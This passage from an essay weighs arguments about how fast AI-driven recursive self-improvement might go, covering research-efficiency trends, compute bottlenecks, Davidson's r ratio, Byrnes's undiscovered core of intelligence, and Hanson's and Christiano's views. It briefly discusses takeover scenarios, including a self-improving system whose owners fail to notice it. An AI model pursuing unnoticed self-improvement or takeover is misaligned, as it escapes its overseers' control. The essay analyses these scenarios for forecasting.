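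*TasteVal* also shows why a takeoff without inventions might still be fast. Models' efficiency at using experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into an existing model of AI progress, in which better research judgment can be enough to cause runaway progress, and the probability of that outcome rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. Caution is also warranted because the problems had clear scores and quick results. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, an earlier Claude model's efficiency fell by about half.

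Another of their measurements, the quality of the models' final results compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of speeding up. The models are getting to good answers much sooner, but they are not improving on the experts' answers nearly as quickly. New ideas may be what would make a difference there.

### Whether the computers set the pace

Even an excellent AI researcher has to wait for its experiments to finish. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

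progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI systems increase a company's research labour tenfold. If the company has no more computing power for experiments, its progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). To go ten times as fast, it also needs ten times the computing power. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the additional computing power that Anthropic would have wanted for its faster researchers. A shortage of computing power would slow down progress through either knowledge or insight, so this argument favours neither.

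Insights that work only at large scale could make the shortage worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough training compute. An AI system with little compute might then discover the successor to the Transformer and gain almost nothing from it. It might not even recognise the discovery, since such an idea can look mediocre in a small test.

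Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem is real but probably small. He uses a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Once AI does the research, more efficient software amounts to more research effort. Each round of improvement then leads to a larger one if r is above 1, even with a fixed number of chips, but the improvements dwindle if r is below 1. The exponent in the rate equation for learning has a similar threshold.

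Past estimates of r may be too high because developers kept buying chips, which made past insights look better. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold. If the company instead tested its 2026 methods with the 2025 budget, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. That is about a quarter less on a logarithmic scale, which would change the forecast only if r was already fairly close to 1. The real correction may be smaller, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computing power grows little between measurements. Davidson wants companies to publish these figures so others can check.

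### An undiscovered core of intelligence

All of this evidence comes from language models and similar systems, and Byrnes thinks they are the wrong place to look. In a 2025 essay, "Foom & Doom 1", he argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. His main reason is that people learned to program computers and fly to the moon with brains that evolved for neither, and without first reading trillions of words. Some general method of learning must therefore exist that needs much less data than a language model does.

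Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to use such a method. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years to take it far beyond human ability. A small team could do that in a year or two. This is close to Yudkowsky's original scenario, and if Byrnes is right, we can learn very little about takeoff from the success of language models.

In his 2026 essay, Byrnes uses the history of language models to support one step of this argument, that researchers usually get close to the limit of a new approach quickly. Some people instead think that any new kind of AI would need thousands of person-years of refinement before it worked well, which would give everyone else time to notice and catch up. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or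 about 30% a year. If these algorithms never had much room to improve, the next approach might also be nearly complete when it first appears.

He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and says he has no experience training language models. The argument also leaves out a lot of work that was not about learning algorithms. By his own account, better data, longer inputs and more efficient use of chips all mattered, and they took many people years. Byrnes replies that the new kind of AI wouldn't rely on training data and would need very little computing power. His argument depends mostly on those two assumptions, and nobody can test them until someone builds the system.

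The brain is also weaker evidence than it looks, because although it shows that a good learner can do without trillions of words, no one has become a physicist without teachers, books and colleagues. Hanson's clever people in the forest have excellent brains but still lose to the rest of us. A machine with a brain-like method might learn from human culture far more efficiently than a language model does, but still depend on that culture. Language models have also begun to prove famous theorems, so it is less obvious than it was in 2025 that new discoveries will require a new kind of AI.

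Hanson still doubts that takeoff would be sudden. In a 2023 essay for the online magazine *Quillette*, he argued that a sudden takeoff requires several unlikely things to happen together. A system assigned to improve itself has to find a method far better than any before it. The method has to work across a very wide range of tasks and keep delivering gains over many orders of magnitude. The system's owners also have to fail to notice this or fail to react.

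That is a good argument against the brain in the basement, but a weaker one against fast progress inside a large company, where the owners are deliberately using AI to improve AI and would notice and welcome the progress. Such a company would have the large amounts of content and computing power that Hanson considered essential, and might still get as far ahead as Yudkowsky feared. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has made a similar point. He finds it even less plausible than before that nine people could take over the world with AI, and thinks the question now is whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow into a $300 trillion one.
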